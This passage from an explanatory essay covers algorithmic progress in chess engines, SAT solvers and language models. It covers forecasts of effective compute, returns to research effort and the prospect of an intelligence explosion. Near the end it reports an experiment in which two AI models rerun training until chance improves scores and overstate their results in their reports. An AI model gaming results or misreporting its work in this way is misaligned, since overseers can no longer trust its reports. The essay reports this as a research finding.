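Stockfish's developers, for example, test changes over thousands of games. Hippke notes that they mostly use games of about 30 seconds because longer ones would take too much time. If draws are ignored, measuring a difference in strength to within about 10 Elo points takes 5,000 games, or 42 hours on one processor core. Measuring it to within 5 points takes 20,000 games, or a week. Most changes to a mature program are worth only a few points, so a team with slow computers couldn't tell the good ones from the bad ones. Once the developers have found a good setting, an old PC can use it without extra computation. The agents that rewrote SAT solvers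 in SATLUTION also relied on large-scale testing.

Small tests of language models can also mislead. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Conversely, near the point where the two curves cross, a transformer would have looked no better than an LSTM, and a researcher limited to runs that small might have given up on it. The 2020 advice on dividing compute was wrong partly because it was based on small models.

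How much algorithmic gains depend on larger computers varies by field. Kadane's method for finding the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list came from reasoning, and a faster computer would not have helped. By contrast, Ho argues that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason at length would probably have achieved little, so nobody could have confirmed that the idea worked until much larger models existed. No good estimate exists of how many improvements in SAT solving, Go or image recognition would have come later if computers had been slower.

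### What happens to the two shares

A statement such as "algorithms contributed half" shows what would have happened without faster computers only if the two causes were independent. For language models, the algorithmic gain is 3,360-fold (11.7 doublings) at the compute budgets of 2023, but 20-fold (4.3 doublings) at 10¹⁶ FLOP. On those figures, somebody using the algorithms of 2023 with only 10¹⁶ FLOP of training compute would get a little over a third of the algorithmic gain, measured in doublings. The other 7.4 doublings are counted as algorithmic progress but also required the extra compute.

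Regressions on published results can't easily show whether algorithmic gains depend on compute. Training compute for notable models grew about fourfold a year, so a gain that depends on compute looks almost the same in the data as one that comes with time regardless of compute.

In chess, however, Stockfish 8 would have beaten the PC programs of 1997 on their own hardware, so a large part of its advantage didn't need a larger computer to run. We can't tell from the matches whether anybody could have written it in 1997, without the machines its developers used to test it.

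## What forecasters of AI infer from these records

Forecasters who want to know when AI will reach some level of ability often begin by estimating how much compute it would take to train such a system. They then project the effective compute of the largest training runs in each future year:

effective compute = computation per dollar × dollars spent × algorithmic efficiency

The forecast date is the year this product passes the requirement. Forecasters calculate the growth in efficiency from a halving time like those measured on ImageNet.

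### From a halving time to a date

The two ImageNet studies put the halving time at 16 and 9 months. Suppose that computation per dollar doubles every two years and that spending on the largest runs doubles every year. In five years, actual compute then grows about 180-fold (5.7 × 32), and better algorithms multiply this:

| After five years | Halving time of 16 months | Halving time of 9 months |
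|---|---|---|
| Doublings of efficiency | 3.75 | 6.67 |
| Growth in efficiency | 13-fold | 102-fold |
| Growth in effective compute | 2,400-fold | 18,400-fold |

The shorter halving time gives 7.5 times as much effective compute but brings the forecast date forward by only about a year, because effective compute then grows 2,400-fold in four years instead of five. The choice of halving time matters more if spending stops growing, because growth that would take five years with the longer halving time would then take 3.4 years with the shorter one.

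The interval around the nine-month estimate, about 4 to 25 months, is much wider than the difference between the two studies' estimates.

Ajeya Cotra, who in 2020 published a forecast of transformative AI (AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did), has explained that she extrapolates past algorithmic progress using rates from Grace's survey and Hernandez and Brown's study. The two sources give quite different rates. Grace put gains from algorithms at 50 to 100% of those from hardware, so if hardware performance doubles every two years, the computation needed for a given result halves every two to four years. Efficiency would then grow 2.4- to 5.7-fold in five years, compared with 13-fold at Hernandez and Brown's rate. Hernandez and Brown concluded from Grace's survey that forecasters should consider including both hardware and algorithms in even a simple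 model of progress.

Epoch AI used the nine-month estimate as the baseline for an interactive forecasting model in 2023. The vision rate enters the model as 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, a 2.5-fold gain, and Epoch AI adjusts it in two ways. A multiplier allows for transformative systems improving faster or slower than image recognisers. Its median in the published settings is about two thirds, which lengthens the halving time from 9 months to nearly 14. The model also slows progress down as the total gain approaches a limit, whose median is about 160,000-fold. Both adjustments come from an internal poll. (The settings also list a vision rate of 0.55 instead of 0.4, apparently left over from an earlier version.)

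Under the model's default settings, effective compute had a 57% chance of reaching the requirement by 2030 and an 85% chance by 2050. Epoch AI did not present these figures as its overall view. The requirement is very uncertain because it depends on how much compute a language model would need before human judges could no longer tell its scientific writing from an expert's.

### Whether narrow fields are a guide to general AI

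One of Cotra's readers found Grace's survey unsatisfying as a basis for such forecasts. He argued that in fields like SAT solving, factoring and scheduling, hundreds of specialists study one problem in great depth to make solutions slightly better. General AI seemed to him to depend more on creative pioneers who find a new way to frame a problem, often with a fairly simple design such as the transformer. He suggested looking at younger fields instead, or asking researchers how much recent breakthroughs had surprised them.

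There are two good replies. First, training a neural network is itself an optimisation problem, a search for the weights that give the smallest error. Developers improve training through years of tuning against fixed scores, much as they improve solvers. Second, the older fields show what sustained effort can achieve after the easy gains have gone. The line between pioneers and specialists is also not very sharp. Clause learning was a new and fairly simple idea, and specialists then spent more than two decades making it fast.

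These replies justify expecting AI algorithms to keep improving, but not assuming a particular rate. *Algorithmic progress in language models* reports that earlier studies often found efficiency doubling every one to two years, with some fields stagnating. For problems with a million items, the median textbook algorithm family takes about five years to double in efficiency. Epoch AI's multiplier allows for this uncertainty, but a poll can't resolve it.

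Cotra also pointed out that a forecaster who adjusts a trend may be adding an effect that the past rate already includes. For example, someone might expect faster progress because more graduates are entering the field, but the number of researchers was already growing in the years that the trend covers.

### Measuring language models directly

Forecasters no longer need to borrow a rate from image recognition, because researchers have estimated rates for language models themselves. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They compared models of different sizes that shared a training recipe, and found that each unit of the natural logarithm of compute added about 0.168 points. Among leading models, capability at a fixed amount of compute rose by 0.297 points a year. The yearly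 gain in efficiency is therefore

exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The 0.168 is an average over three families of four models each. Separately, the families give central estimates of 4-fold, 5-fold and 20-fold a year, and the full range of uncertainty runs from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold. In his essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho guesses 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. His guess covers all stages of training and includes better data as well as better algorithms.

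In *The Price of Progress* (2026), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues calculated what it cost to run language models on three tests, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied the price of each token, a short piece of text, by the number of tokens a model used. Among models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

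Cheaper hardware and stronger competition explain part of this fall. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models. Any company can download and run these models, so sellers can charge little more than the computing costs. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left a gain of about 3-fold a year from algorithms.

This result supports a fast rate of progress in running models, but not necessarily in training them. Some of the saving probably comes from spending more on training, for example by using a large model to teach a small one. The rate also depends on the target score. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the price of reaching a given score fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest, before any adjustment for hardware or competition. Meanwhile, the price of running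 the newest leading models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because they are larger and produce more text while reasoning.

The choice among these rates matters far more than the choice between the two ImageNet estimates. Over five years, a 3-fold annual gain multiplies efficiency by 243, and a 10-fold annual gain multiplies it by 100,000.

### Returns to research effort

If improvements get harder to find, steady progress takes ever more research. Economists measure this with the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when research input doubles. Doubling the input eventually quadruples efficiency if r is 2, but raises it by only 41% if r is 0.5.

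Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is efficiency, I is research input and θ is a constant. The exponent β shows how quickly ideas get harder to find as efficiency rises. The exponent λ shows how much additional research helps at any one time, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. When efficiency and research input both grow at steady rates, the right-hand side has to stay constant, which gives

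r = λ / β = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research input

A halving time measured in the past therefore reflects how fast the field was growing then. The estimate of r for computer vision is 1.44. At that value, if research input grew 20% a year, the halving time would eventually be about two years and eight months instead of nine months.

The value of r matters even more if AI systems do the research. A gain in efficiency then lets the same computers run more AI researchers, who find the next gain. Suppose that research input grows in proportion to efficiency, λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year:

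| Doubling of efficiency | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 24 months | 12 months | 8.5 months |
| Third | 48 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Fourth | 96 months | 12 months | 4.2 months |

Without any new hardware, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Such an acceleration would be the intelligence explosion that interested MIRI.

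Erdil and colleagues estimated r for five kinds of software. The last column divides the two growth rates directly, and the other estimates come from statistical models that allow for random variation in progress:

| Field | Estimate of r | Uncertainty | Ratio of growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4.17 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.66 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.45 |
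| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.51 |
| Chess (Stockfish) | 0.83 | standard error of 0.15 | 2.4 |

Chess has by far the best data. Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of Stockfish's strength and used the number of tests its developers ran each day as the research input. Efficiency grew 55% a year and testing grew 23%, a ratio of 2.4, but the full model's estimate of r is only a third of that. Even with this data, developers may have run more tests when progress looked promising, which would distort the estimate.

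The estimate for each of the other four fields compares a single overall rate of progress with the number of people publishing on the subject. The results therefore depend heavily on the starting assumptions about β and λ, and the data can't show whether the equation fits these fields.

SAT solving has the highest r because the field grew slowly, not because solvers improved unusually fast. Its r of 4.17 implies that the number of authors rose only about 9% a year, compared with nearly 90% in computer vision. The estimate also rests on a doubtful rate of progress. Erdil and colleagues assumed that solvers double in efficiency every two years, the doubling time of Moore's law, because the time leap challenge found algorithms at least as important as hardware. But the challenge measured hardware progress on a single core, which was much slower than Moore's law. If solvers instead needed 10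 to 19% less time each year, as in Grace's competition data, r would fall to between 1.3 and 2.5.

The estimate of r for computer vision may be too low. Erdil and colleagues counted only authors who worked on both computer vision and deep learning, a group that was still small in 2012 and so could grow very quickly. They note that a broader count usually grows more slowly in a new field, which would raise the estimate.

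For today's AI companies, the answer depends on what counts as research input. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* recommends averaging the growth in researchers, in compute for experiments and in compute for running AI researchers, weighted by what is spent on each. Tadepalli puts the growth in staff at leading AI companies at 0.86 a year on a logarithmic scale, or about 2.4-fold, and cites a rate of 1.15 if compute for experiments is included. Dividing several published rates of efficiency growth by these two figures gives very different values of r:

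| Yearly gain in efficiency | r, counting staff only | r, counting staff and experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small training runs) | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| 2.5-fold (largest training runs) | 1.07 | 0.80 |
| 3-fold (main stage of training) | 1.28 | 0.96 |
| 10-fold (all stages of training) | 2.68 | 2.00 |

In the two middle rows, counting the experiments is enough to move r from above 1 to below it.

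### Efficiency and capability

Jones's equation treats research as a single quantity, so enough copies of a weak AI system could replace a brilliant researcher. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates efficiency from capability. In his October 2026 model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. The tasks depend on each other, so the ones only people can do eventually limit progress on the rest. If capability rises without efficiency, a fixed stock of chips must be spread over more and more tasks. An explosion therefore requires returns above 1 for both capability and efficiency.

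The relevant efficiency is that of running AI systems, because it determines how many AI researchers the available chips can support. Tadepalli averages four rates, giving half the weight to the price-based estimate and a sixth each to the ImageNet estimate and two estimates for training language models. The average is 0.92 on a logarithmic scale, and dividing it by the growth in staff gives returns of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The ImageNet rate equals the average, so leaving it out would not change the central estimate.

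To measure capability, Tadepalli uses METR's data on the longest tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete with a 50% chance of success. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of its growth to better software. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining work. The resulting estimate of returns is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

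Both returns were above 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, and efficiency had the lower returns in 80%. The results support the view that an explosion is possible and that efficiency is more likely than capability to prevent it. They don't establish a 49% probability, as he stresses, because the inputs are noisy and come from different periods. His model also omits the compute used in experiments. Ho points to a related obstacle, that AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips might be unable to get gains that appear only in larger training runs.

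### AI systems that try to invent training methods

Researchers have also begun to test directly whether AI can do this kind of work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a better method for the later stages of training a language model. The standard for comparison was a recent method by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither Claude Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol had seen this method, and each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

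On a generous count, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. The figure was 15% at similar running times and without the gains that came from repeating runs. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, which Fable 5 described in its working notes as fishing for better results. Their reports overstated how new and useful the methods were, so a person would have to check everything.

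The human method was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Astra did best by partly rebuilding the method, but still fell short of the original result. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both bottlenecks.

The experiment is evidence that these models could not yet replace researchers on a whole project of this kind. But it covers only one invention, and it sets a demanding standard because the human method had already succeeded. A typical human team with the same budget might also have failed. The experiment also does not measure how much AI speeds up researchers who direct it and check its work.

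AI systems do better when they can easily check whether a change helps, as they can when rewriting SAT solvers. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* warns that most tests of AI research consist of narrow tasks of this kind. Cunningham and Shetty's 2026 essay *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes a success on one such task in January 2026, when an AI system made a piece of GPU code for predicting protein structures more than 15% faster than the best human version. Experts judged that the system had used much the same strategy as the best human programmers but carried it out better.

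The same essay contrasts such gains with deeper human contributions to the contest to train small language models quickly. Muon, which came from original research, cut the training time by 21%, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, while the three AI contributions listed in *Aster* each saved less than 2%. Muon's gain was larger partly because it arrived in 2024, when the contest was new and large improvements were easier to find.
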